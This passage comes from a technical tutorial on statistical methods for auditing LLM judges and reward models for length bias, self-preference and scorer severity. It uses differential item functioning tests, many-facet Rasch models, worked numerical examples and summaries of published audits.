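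An auditor who prefers the Mantel–Haenszel test can pair it with a second test of whether the odds ratio rises or falls across the strata. *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity* (Penfield, 2003) reports simulations in which the combination kept false alarms low and detected DIF well under various conditions.

Logistic regression can use finely graded quality ratings without sorting them into strata, but it assumes that the log odds rise linearly with quality. If the relationship is curved and longer responses are better on average, the coefficient for length can reflect some of that curvature and be mistaken for bias. A simple check is to add a nonlinear term for quality or to give each quality level its own constant.

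### Tests that use several criteria

Tests based on item response theory need several verdicts on each response, so they suit an LLM judge that marks each response as passing or failing on, say, 20 criteria. The auditor fits one Rasch model to the verdicts on long responses and another to the verdicts on short ones, which gives each criterion two difficulty estimates. A criterion shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for short responses than for equally good long ones.

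The two sets of difficulties are not directly comparable, because a Rasch model has no natural zero point and software usually sets the average ability in each group to zero. If long responses are really 0.5 logits better than short ones, every criterion will look 0.5 logits easier for them. Lord's statistic removes this shift by subtracting the average difference. In the form that Traxler, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory*, use, with the groups changed to long and short responses, it is:

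Lᵢ = 2.35 × [(bᵢ,short − bᵢ,long) − average of this difference over all criteria]

The factor of 2.35 again gives the delta scale, though here a positive value means that the criterion is harder for short responses.

The Wald test compares such a difference with its uncertainty. For a single difficulty on a common scale, it divides the squared difference by the sum of the two squared standard errors. A difference of 0.4 logits with standard errors of 0.1 gives 0.16 / 0.02 = 8, well above the 5% cutoff of 3.84. If the model also estimates how sharply each criterion separates good responses from bad, the test can compare both parameters together, which covers non-uniform DIF as well.

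Traxler and colleagues applied Lord's statistic and the Mantel–Haenszel test to a 30-question physics test that university instructors have used for decades. Among more than 5,000 students, they found six questions that were substantially unfair to women and two that favored women. Removing all the significantly unfair questions halved the gender gap in their main sample. No single physics concept or prior experience explained why these questions worked differently for women and men.

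Subtracting the average has a serious drawback in an audit of a scorer, because it removes any bias that is equal across criteria. Suppose an LLM judge is 0.5 logits more generous to long responses on all 20 criteria. The data will look exactly as they would if long responses were 0.5 logits better and the judge were fair, and Lord's statistic will be zero for every criterion. The statistic can show that a judge favors length more on "well explained" than on "states no falsehoods", but an auditor needs an outside measure of quality to tell whether the judge favors length overall. A scalar reward model gives only one score per response, so these tests do not apply to it unless the auditor treats several reward models as the items.

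### Purifying the matching score

When the matching score is a total or average of the same items being tested, biased items distort it. Purification removes them from the score in rounds. The auditor tests every item, drops the flagged ones from the matching score, and tests every item again, until the same items are flagged twice in a row.

In the earlier example, five scorers have length bonuses of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits, which average 0.28. Suppose the auditor removes any scorer more than 0.43 logits from the average, which is the border between categories A and B. The auditor first removes only the scorer with the 0.8 bonus, which is 0.52 above the average. The average then falls to 0.15, which leaves the scorer with the 0.6 bonus 0.45 above it, so the auditor removes that scorer too. The average of the remaining three is 0, so they correctly appear fair, and the auditor can measure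 the other two scorers' bonuses correctly against them.

Purification can also introduce error. Suppose the bonuses are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and −0.6, so the average is already right. If sampling error leads the auditor to flag only the scorer with the positive bonus, the average of the remaining scorers drops to −0.15, and the fair scorers appear to favor length. Zwick's review found that, in exams, purification improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction and can weaken it when the directions balance. She recommends purification when nothing is known about the likely pattern, which is probably the case for length bias now that some reward models penalize verbosity instead of rewarding it.

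More elaborate versions use item response models. The program lordif, which Briggs's tutorial demonstrates, estimates each examinee's ability from all the items and tests the items by logistic regression. It then gives each flagged item separate parameters for the two groups, estimates the abilities again, and repeats the cycle. *Assessing measurement equivalence of the Danish and Dutch Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire* uses a Wald test to find questions without DIF, then uses them as anchors to test the rest.

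None of this is necessary when the matching criterion is a separate human rating, because the scorer under test did not contribute to it. If the human rating is a sum of scores on several criteria, and raters seem to favor length on some of them, an auditor can still purify it.

The choice of test depends mostly on the scorer's output and the quality measure:

| Test | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
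| Mantel–Haenszel | Yes-or-no outcomes with a few clear quality levels | Misses effects that reverse as quality rises |
| Logistic regression | Yes-or-no outcomes with finely graded quality ratings | Can report false bias if the assumed curve is wrong |
| Lord's or Wald test | Many pass-or-fail criteria for each response | Misses a bias that affects every criterion equally |

### From exam questions to algorithms

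Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, extend DIF to algorithms that make decisions about people. Their version, differential algorithmic functioning (DAF), uses three variables: the decision D, a group G such as race or gender, and a "fair attribute" W that may legitimately affect the decision. An algorithm shows DAF if people with the same W have different chances of a given decision depending on their group:

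P(D = 1 | W, G = g) ≠ P(D = 1 | W, G = g′)

For a reward model, D would be acceptance, W would be quality and G would be the cue. Like differential functioning in exam questions, DAF can be uniform or non-uniform. Suk and Han caution that DAF shows only that an algorithm may be unfair.

They adapt the Mantel–Haenszel test and logistic regression, and add a third test that does not assume a particular curve. In this test, a combination of machine-learning models predicts the decision from W alone, and the prediction errors are compared between the two groups. A difference in average error indicates uniform DAF, and a difference in average squared error indicates non-uniform DAF. Comparing average errors would work well on raw reward scores too. The squared errors would be harder to interpret, since they would also differ if the scores of long responses were noisier.

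Suk and Han tried the tests on an algorithm that recommends which American kindergarten pupils should repeat the year. They trained it on 60 characteristics of 11,532 pupils and used earlier test scores as the fair attribute. They turned the algorithm's probability for each pupil into a decision using cutoffs from 0.25 to 0.50. At cutoffs up to 0.40, most of the tests found DAF by gender, race, ethnicity and poverty, although the Mantel–Haenszel test and logistic regression did not always find it for poverty. Suk and Han conclude that a cutoff above 0.40 can eliminate DAF.

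That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A higher cutoff selects fewer pupils, so the tests are less likely to detect a real difference. The results are mainly p-values, which can't distinguish a small effect from a small sample. At a cutoff of 0.45, the groups' curves mostly coincide, but Suk and Han note some differences by race and poverty among the lowest-achieving pupils. Converting reward scores into accept-or-reject decisions before testing them creates the same problem, which can usually be avoided by analyzing the scores themselves.

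### Reward scores and pairs of responses

For a scalar reward model, ordinary linear regression can replace the logistic version:

score = prompt constant + βq + γL + δqL + error

The prompt constant limits the comparison to responses to the same prompt, so a topic that attracts both long answers and high scores does not create a false length effect. L can now be the actual length, for example in hundreds of words. γ measures uniform DIF and δ measures non-uniform DIF. If the auditor first subtracts the average quality from q, γ is the effect of length on a response of average quality. The standard errors should allow for similarities between responses to the same prompt. *Package ‘difR’* (2025) describes software for such tests with yes-or-no, multi-category and continuous outcomes.

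γ alone is hard to interpret because the spread of reward scores differs between models. The ratio γ/β is more useful because it expresses the bonus in units of quality. If one point on the human rating scale raises the score by 1.2 and 100 extra words raise it by 0.3, then 100 extra words raise the score as much as a quarter of a point on the rating scale does.

Many audits use pairs of responses to the same prompt. Leaving out the δ term and subtracting the equation for response B from the one for response A removes the prompt constant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is the log odds that A wins, which gives:

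logit P(A preferred) = β(q_A − q_B) + γ(L_A − L_B)

With the numbers above, a response 200 words longer than an equally good one has log odds of winning of 0.6, which is a 65% chance. The shorter response would have to be half a quality point better to have an equal chance. To test for non-uniform DIF, the auditor adds the term δ(q_A L_A − q_B L_B) to the model.

An auditor who has the reward model's scores can fit this equation to the score gaps by linear regression, which uses the size of each gap and not just which response won. If the scorer only picks a winner, as many LLM judges do, the auditor needs logistic regression instead. The basic equation has no constant because swapping A and B should reverse the result. A constant is worth adding for a judge that reads both responses together, because it measures any preference for the response shown first.

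Leaving quality out of the regression can badly distort the estimate of γ. If quality tends to rise by half a point for every additional 100 words, a regression on length alone would estimate the length effect as 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, three times its true size. Random error in the quality ratings distorts the estimate in the same way, but less severely.

When an LLM judge grades on a scale, say from 1 to 5, a cue's effect can differ from step to step. Length might make a judge more likely to raise an answer from 1 to 2 but less likely to raise it from 4 to 5, and a single overall measure would average the two effects. Penfield, Gattamorta and Childs, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Using Differential Step Functioning*, recommend testing each step separately (whether the score is at least 2, at least 3, and so on). In one extreme simulation, where the effect changed direction between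 steps, the step-by-step test detected it 85% of the time. The overall test detected it 4.5% of the time, about as often as it would raise a false alarm if there were no effect.

### Length controls on leaderboards

Public leaderboards began using regressions of this kind in 2024. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) adjusts for answer length in a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. A logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how much its length differs from the baseline's, and how difficult the instruction is. The length term levels off, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. Setting this term to zero gives the win rate the model would have had with answers of equal length.

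The adjustment made the benchmark much harder to game. Before the adjustment, the baseline, a version of GPT-4, won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to give detail. Afterward, it won 41.9% and 51.6%.

This regression estimates one overall strength for each model and lets that strength vary with the difficulty of the instruction, but it has no independent rating of each answer's quality. If a model's longer answers also tend to be its better ones, the length term will absorb some of the difference in quality. Dubois and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit this by cutting short a model's weak answers. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and remove them. To prevent this, they added a mild penalty that keeps the length coefficient small unless the data strongly support a larger one.

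LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, similarly added differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists to the Bradley–Terry model behind Arena's rankings. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later added emoji and emotional tone. Arena acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may accompany better answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a 2025 leaderboard that uses the same method to control for length, formatting and loading time. These adjustments are useful for ranking models, but without a quality rating for each answer they cannot show whether a judge or a voter overvalues length.

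### Do LLM judges favor their own answers?

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected such ratings in *Play Favorites* to find out whether LLM judges favor their own output. The cue here is authorship, which an auditor cannot easily add or remove by editing.

Nine language models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 question answering and summarization prompts, which produced 5,364 completions. The same nine models then judged the completions on six dimensions: completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. Three trained people also rated every completion on every dimension, and the average of their ratings served as the reference score S.

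The regression for judge j's rating of a completion on dimension d is:

rating = α + δⱼ + βⱼS + γⱼ(own) + λ(same family) + η_d + error

δⱼ allows one judge to be more generous than another, and βⱼ measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the human ones. "Own" equals 1 if the judge wrote the completion, and "same family" equals 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote it. So γⱼ is the judge's self-bias and λ is the family bias, while η_d allows for differences between dimensions. This is a regression test for uniform DIF, fitted to several judges at once. It has no product of "own" and S, so it doesn't test whether self-bias changes with quality.

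The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own completions higher than the human ratings would justify. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B rated its own completions too low, especially on faithfulness. The Claude and GPT judges also favored other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02, with most average ratings between 0.90 and 1. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were also only about 0.02 apart, so a bias of that size could change their order.

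Spiliopoulou and colleagues use a simulation to explain why the reference score is necessary. They set β to 0.8 and γ to 0.25, so a judge rates its own completion 0.25 higher than an equally good one from another model. If the judge's completions are 0.3 worse on average, the raw gap in ratings is 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.25 = 0.01, and the judge appears unbiased. If they are 0.3 better, the gap is 0.49, almost twice the real bias. Earlier studies that only compared a judge's ratings of itself and of others could have missed the bias or overstated it. Comparing a judge's ratings of its own completions with human ratings doesn't solve the problem, because a judge that rates every model's completions higher than humans do will appear to favor itself.

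The reference score also changed the result for length. The judges gave longer completions higher ratings, but this association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human ratings. The judges apparently valued length about as much as the human raters did. These data can't show whether the humans valued it too much.

The self-bias results held under other forms of regression, with controls for length, and with ratings from a separate family of models in place of the human ones. But error in the human ratings may account for part of the pattern. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, averaged only 0.28, although all three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time. Matching on noisy ratings makes a scorer appear to favor whichever group is really better. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the strongest models, had positive self-bias, and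 Llama 3 8B, among the weakest, had negative self-bias, as rating error would produce. Removing the two weakest models also slightly reduced the estimates. Rating error is a less convincing explanation for the family bias, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the ratings of older, weaker Claude models.

All nine judges rated all nine models, so a stricter test could add a constant to the regression for each model rated. The self-bias coefficient would then measure whether a judge rates its own completions higher than the other judges do, after adjusting for how generous each judge is. If a model's completions had a strength that the human raters missed but that raised every judge's ratings, that strength would no longer look like self-bias.

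## Measuring severity with a many-facet Rasch model

Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted a regression that gives each judge a constant for its generosity. A many-facet Rasch model also estimates one constant per scorer, called its severity, but it suits marks in ordered categories, because the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. It can also compare scorers who graded different responses.

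### The model

For response n, criterion i and scorer j, the model is:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

P_k is the probability of a mark of k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the mark just below it. The left side is therefore the log odds of the higher of two neighboring marks. The terms on the right are all in logits:

- θ_n is the quality of the response.
- δ_i is the difficulty of the criterion. "States no falsehoods" may be harder to satisfy than "answers in English". (δ does not stand for a DIF effect here.)
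- α_j is the severity of the scorer, with higher values for harsher scorers.
- τ_k is the threshold for mark k, which is how hard it is to get k instead of k − 1, whoever is scoring.

Suppose marks run from 0 to 2, the thresholds are −1 and 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and a response has a quality of 1. For a scorer with a severity of 0, the log odds are 2 for a mark of 1 over 0, and 0 for a mark of 2 over 1. The probabilities of marks 0, 1 and 2 are in the ratio 1 : e² : e², or 6%, 47% and 47%, and the average mark is 1.40. For a scorer with a severity of 1, the ratio is 1 : e : 1, which gives 21%, 58% and 21%, and the average mark falls to 1.00. The same one-logit increase in severity lowers the average mark by less when the average is already near 0 or 2.

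Scorers may also differ in how they use the scale. Linacre and colleagues refitted the model to their histotechnology exam data with separate thresholds for each judge, since some judges gave the top mark far more readily than others. The range of severities doubled, from 0.86 to 1.72 logits, but the ranking of candidates hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998). Linacre and colleagues caution that separate thresholds make the results less general, because each new judge needs a set of new parameters instead of one.

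### Collecting ratings and fitting the model

In a crossed design, every scorer marks every response, which costs much less with machines than with people. In a linked design, each scorer marks only some of the responses, but enough responses are shared to connect all the scorers, either directly or through other scorers. Without any overlap, we can't tell whether low scores come from harsh scorers or bad responses.

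Because a Rasch model has no natural zero point, auditors usually set the average severity to zero or give a trusted human reference a severity of zero. Setting the average to zero makes each severity relative to the panel, so a scorer can become "lenient" because harsher scorers joined. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits separate models to human and LLM raters and sets the average severity to zero in both, so its severities can't show whether the LLMs were harsher than the human raters.

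Software then searches for the parameter values that make the observed marks most likely. In a Rasch model, these values make the expected total for each response, criterion and scorer equal the actual total. A response that gets the top mark from every scorer on every criterion has no finite quality estimate, because a higher value would always fit slightly better.

Each severity estimate has a standard error, which ranged from 0.07 to 0.13 logits in the histotechnology exam. A chi-square test of whether all 15 judges were equally severe gave a statistic of 116, above the 29 needed for significance at the 1% level.

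A significant difference in severity may still be too small to matter, so it helps to convert severities back into marks. A response's "fair score" is the mark expected from a scorer of average severity. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, calculated fair scores for a German test that foreign students take to enter university. The 29 writing raters were experienced, trained and licensed, but their severities spanned 4.26 logits. Two candidates who both averaged 4.50 had fair scores of 4.85 and 4.03, and the second had been marked by two very lenient raters. Using fair scores would have changed the final level of 13.5% of candidates in writing and 17.1% in speaking.

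### An example with two scorers and three responses

Suppose two LLM judges mark responses as passing or failing on 30 equally difficult criteria. With only two possible marks, there is a single threshold, which we can set to zero. Scorer A marks responses 1 and 2, and scorer B marks responses 2 and 3. The table shows how many criteria each response passed:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
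|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 20 | 24 | not scored |
| Scorer B | not scored | 15 | 20 |

Responses 1 and 3 have the same raw score. But on response 2, which both judges marked, the log odds of a pass are log(24/6) = 1.39 for A and log(15/15) = 0 for B. So B is 1.39 logits harsher. If the average severity is zero, A's severity is −0.69 and B's is 0.69.

Adding the scorer's severity to the log odds gives each response's quality:

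- Response 1: log(20/10) − 0.69 = 0
- Response 2: log(24/6) − 0.69 = 0.69, or log(15/15) + 0.69 = 0.69
- Response 3: log(20/10) + 0.69 = 1.39

Response 3 is therefore 1.39 logits better than response 1, despite the equal raw scores.

This conclusion depends entirely on response 2. The standard error of the difference in severity is √(1/24 + 1/6 + 1/15 + 1/15) = 0.58, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.53. There is also no way to check the model, because it has four free parameters and only four counts to fit.

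Filling the two gaps in the table would help with both problems. The model predicts that A would pass response 3 on about 27 criteria and that B would pass response 1 on 10. If both predictions held, the standard error would fall to about 0.35. If B instead passed response 1 on 18 criteria, B would be almost as lenient as A on that response, and a single severity value would not describe B well.

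### Checking the fit

Fit statistics measure how far a scorer's marks are from the model's predictions. If x is the actual mark, E the expected mark and V the variance that the model predicts, then for each scorer:

outfit = average of (x − E)² / V

infit = Σ(x − E)² / ΣV

Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. In the earlier example with marks from 0 to 2, the scorer with a severity of 0 had an expected mark of 1.40 and a variance of 0.37. If that scorer gave the response a 0, the mark would enter the outfit average as 5.4, so outfit is sensitive to isolated unexpected marks. Infit gives less weight to marks on very good or very bad responses, where V is small, so it mostly reflects persistent inconsistency.

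A scorer with a mean-square fit value above 1 is more erratic than the model expects, and one with a value below 1 is more predictable. A common rule accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, and a stricter one accepts 0.7 to 1.3. Very low values can come from a scorer who stays near the middle of the scale or gives similar marks on every criterion.

Sachdeva and Boudol explain that the Rasch tradition treats poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the trait, not as a reason to change the model. They apply the same reasoning to the thresholds, which should rise from one mark to the next. If the thresholds don't rise in order, some mark is never the most likely at any level of quality, and the scale may have too many categories.

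People and LLMs can disagree about particular responses even after adjusting for severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* compares eight human raters with 17 small open-weight LLMs on 1,600 news summaries. The two panels' quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37. The study also measured how far the marks for each summary, on each dimension, differed from the Rasch model's predictions, and these deviations had a rank correlation of only 0.09 between the panels. When the researchers kept only the three human experts and the seven largest LLMs, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the one for deviations stayed at 0.09. The LLMs' marks deviated unusually often on factual consistency, while people's did so more often on coherence.

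Good fit doesn't rule out a bonus that every scorer shares, because the model will treat it as quality.

### An audit of twelve LLM judges

Sunkavalli carried out the most thorough audit of this kind so far, and fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. Twelve LLM judges from four providers scored 977 Brazilian practice essays for ENEM, the national secondary school exam, and 11 of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays from the ASAP dataset. Each judge scored each of its essays three times, and the calls cost about $460 in total.

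The table shows how six of the judges scored the Brazilian essays:

| Judge | Average score relative to humans (out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The 219-point gap between the most lenient and the harshest judge has a 95% confidence interval of 212 to 226. The two trained human raters in each set of ASAP essays differed on average by at most 1% of the score range, while the most lenient and harshest judges differed by 15% to 33%. Part of this contrast arises because 11 raters usually span a wider range than two. But the standard deviation of the judges' severities was also 8 to 15 times the value implied by the human pairs.

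The zero point of the severity scale is less certain than the differences between judges. The Brazilian human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and the dataset doesn't identify the raters. If those raters were generous, all the judges would look harsher than they are, but the differences between judges would stay the same.

The model fitted poorly. Infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, probably because each judge gave all five marks for an essay in a single reply, so the marks were not independent. Sunkavalli therefore treated the model as a description, checked the severities against simple averages, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole essays. Every method ranked the judges in the same order of severity. Simple averages compare judges fairly in a complete crossed design because every judge scores the same essays.

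Severity also depended on the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges kept nearly the same order of severity (Kendall's rank correlation was 0.89). Rewording the English rubric changed the order much more, with a correlation of 0.56. An auditor should therefore measure severity with the exact prompt the judge will use.

Severity also sometimes varied with essay quality. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Error in the human scores would produce the same pattern, so Sunkavalli grouped the ASAP essays by one human rater's score and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scores in two of the four essay sets, but not in the third, and the pattern reversed in the fourth. A single correction for severity would be enough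 for some sets but not for others.

### Two hypotheses that failed and one unresolved

Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with humans. To test this, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half, and ranked the judges again by weighted kappa. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was 0.029. This result did not support the hypothesis, though the test could not have distinguished swaps smaller than 0.107 from chance.

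Another hypothesis was that a new version of a judge could become harsher or more lenient while its agreement with humans stayed the same. Severity shifted in all five comparisons between versions, but agreement also clearly changed in four of them.

Sunkavalli leaves open whether the judges show more halo than human raters. Halo was measured as the correlation between a judge's marks on different criteria after the Rasch model had accounted for quality and severity. The judges averaged 0.26 on the Brazilian essays, compared with 0.15 for human raters on English essays, which narrowly met the planned criterion for excess halo. But the two groups had marked different essays on different criteria. When judges and people marked the same English essays on the same traits, the judges showed less halo. On one set of essays, the median judge's correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for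 the human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli added this check after seeing the original result. In a separate test, asking for each criterion in its own call roughly halved the median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Version changes and calibration

The largest shift was from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, which scored the same essays 133 points lower. Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The smallest shift was 19 points, between two versions of Claude Opus. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next would see a large drop in scores even if its pupils wrote equally well. All the judges ran on a hosted platform, so some of the shifts may come from changes in the serving software rather than in the models.

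Rescoring the same 20 essays and running a paired t-test would detect four of these five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, would take about 100 essays.

The same approach can correct a judge's severity. Sunkavalli took a sample of essays with human scores, called anchors, and subtracted the judge's average deviation on them from all its other scores. The table shows the typical error (the root mean square difference from the human score) on essays outside the sample, averaged over the judges:

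| Correction | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average deviation on 10 anchors | 167 |
| Average deviation on 30 anchors | 162 |
| Average deviation on 100 anchors | 160 |
| Straight-line adjustment on 100 anchors | 154 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 10 essays. A constant can't remove the remaining error, which is mostly disagreement about individual essays, including error in the human scores. Averaging several scores from the same judge doesn't remove it either, because the judge tends to make the same errors each time.

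The correction matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's, and 1% did the reverse. Calibration on 100 anchors reduced the share wrongly failed to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed to 16%, so over a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

### Ten language models and two human raters

Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, found smaller differences between most LLMs, and a larger one between people. Thirty American college students each wrote four texts in Chinese. Two certified human raters and ten LLMs scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The table shows some of the results for overall scores, with a standard error of 0.11 for each severity:

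| Rater | Severity in logits | Infit |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater 2 | −0.81 | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.37 | 1.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.30 | 1.01 |
| Human rater 1 | −0.20 | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.22 |

The two human raters differed in severity by 0.61 logits, and eight of the ten LLMs were closer to rater 1 than rater 2 was, perhaps partly because rater 1 trained the LLMs with scored examples. So an LLM that differs in severity from one human rater may still be within the normal human range, and an audit with only one human rater can't show whether it is.

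Jiao and colleagues suggest that the human raters' low infit could mean they kept to the middle of the scale. The humans may instead have been more consistent than the LLMs. The model assumes the same amount of randomness for every rater, and the LLMs largely determine that amount because they make up ten of the twelve raters.

Severity also varied by criterion. Gemini 2.0's severity was 0.38 for completing the task and 1.06 for use of language. Trained human raters have the same problem. In the German writing test, Eckes found that 38% of the combinations of rater and criterion departed significantly from the rater's overall severity.

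With only 30 students, the study is better suited to demonstrating the method than to ranking the models. The journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), advises against using the study to rank the models or choose the best one.

### Why constant severity cancels in a reward model

Suppose a reward model becomes harsher and subtracts a constant c from every score. The probability that people prefer A to B, according to the model, is then:

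σ((r_A − c) − (r_B − c)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The constant c cancels out of the preference probabilities. Training uses only these probabilities, so every value of c gives the same loss, and the preference data cannot determine which is right. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A reward model could be 5 points harsher on medical questions than on poetry and fit the data equally well.

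Best-of-n selection also picks the same response as before.

For reinforcement learning, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the constant doesn't change the best possible outcome. With a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the optimal language model gives response y to prompt x the probability:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

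π_ref is the starting model. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting c from every score multiplies the numerator by e^(−c/β). It also multiplies every term in Z(x) by e^(−c/β), so the two changes cancel.

For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, scored 1 and 0, and the starting model gives them equally often. If β is 0.5, the optimal model gives the higher-scoring response with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 88%. If both scores fall by 3, the probability is e^(−4) / (e^(−4) + e^(−6)), which is also 88%. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves the same result for rankings of more than two responses and for a version of reinforcement learning that rewards variety.

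Some training algorithms remove the constant explicitly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as the main difference between GRPO and two of its variants. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that the two steps together cancel the effect of adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them by a positive number.

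Severity cancels only if it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not cancel when it varies with a cue or with the model that wrote the response. *CHARM* (2025) corrects for the variation by response model by estimating an offset for each model from its Chatbot Arena rating.

### Where severity still matters

Severity matters whenever a score is compared with something other than scores from the same reward model for the same prompt.

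**Fixed cutoffs.** A developer might block responses that score below a safety threshold or send low-scoring ones to a stronger model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that such uses need an extra step that converts reward scores into calibrated probabilities. For example, an auditor can have people judge whether a sample of responses is acceptable and then use their labels to estimate the probability of acceptance at each score.

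Developers often use a score to decide which examples to train on. *FineInstructions* (2026) keeps synthetic questions and answers that an LLM judge scores at 4 or more out of 5, so a harsher judge would discard more of them. *CuratorKIT* (2026) can filter preference pairs by requiring the chosen response to score above a threshold and the rejected one to score below it. With a threshold of 0.7, a pair passes if the chosen response scores 0.8 and the rejected one 0.6. The same pair would fail if the judge were 0.15 harsher, because the chosen response would score 0.65, or 0.15 more lenient, because the rejected response would score 0.75.

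Filtering can also change the mix of topics. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) has a reward model rate several responses to each synthetic prompt and uses the lowest rating as the prompt's score. Applying one cutoff to all prompts shifted the distribution of topics because some topics scored higher than others. *CoT-Self-Instruct* instead generates several prompts from the same set of examples and keeps the best one. Some of the gap between topics may reflect real differences in quality, but the reward model's arbitrary constants could produce the same effect.

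**Mixing scorers.** Suppose one reward model gives responses A and B scores of 1.0 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.6. A cautious developer who uses each response's lower score would choose B, which has 0.5 against A's 0.2. Adding 2 points to all of the second model's scores wouldn't change its preferences, but the lower scores would become 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, so the developer would choose A. The average of the two models favors A by 0.05 in both cases. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the minimum and the median are therefore meaningless for reward models with different constants. The paper's solution is to add a small training penalty, proportional to (r_chosen + r_rejected)², which pushes the two scores in each pair to average zero.

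This penalty makes scores from different reward models comparable on the same prompt, but not across prompts. A pair of excellent responses to one prompt and a pair of terrible responses to another would each average about zero. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as whether a text is toxic, don't have this problem, because the labels fix the zero point.

A chatbot's average score can rise from 1.2 to 1.9 after a developer retrains the reward model, even if the chatbot hasn't improved. Scoring the same responses with both versions of the reward model shows how much of the change comes from the retraining. One average correction, like the one Sunkavalli used for LLM judges, may not be enough for a reward model, because the shift can differ from prompt to prompt. A safer method is to keep a fixed reference response for each prompt and report how far each new response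 scores above or below it, because any constant added to all of a prompt's scores then cancels, as it does in training.

If a developer needs to measure a reward model's severity on an absolute scale, that scale must come from human ratings. The many-facet model can estimate severity only after the auditor converts the continuous reward scores into ordered categories. A linear regression of reward scores on human ratings avoids that step, and its intercept shows how high or low the reward model scores at a given level of quality.

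## Testing whether severity depends on a cue

Constant severity is harmless in most uses of a reward model, but severity that changes with a cue such as length or formatting is a problem. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), rating models typically treat a rater's severity as the same for everyone rated, which may be unrealistic. A test for differential rater functioning drops this assumption and checks whether a scorer's severity changes with a cue.

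### A separate severity for each condition

To measure it, an auditor adds one term to the many-facet Rasch model:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k − β_jm

Here m is the level of the cue, such as long or short, and β_jm is how much harsher than usual scorer j is at that level. A length bonus appears as a negative β for long responses.

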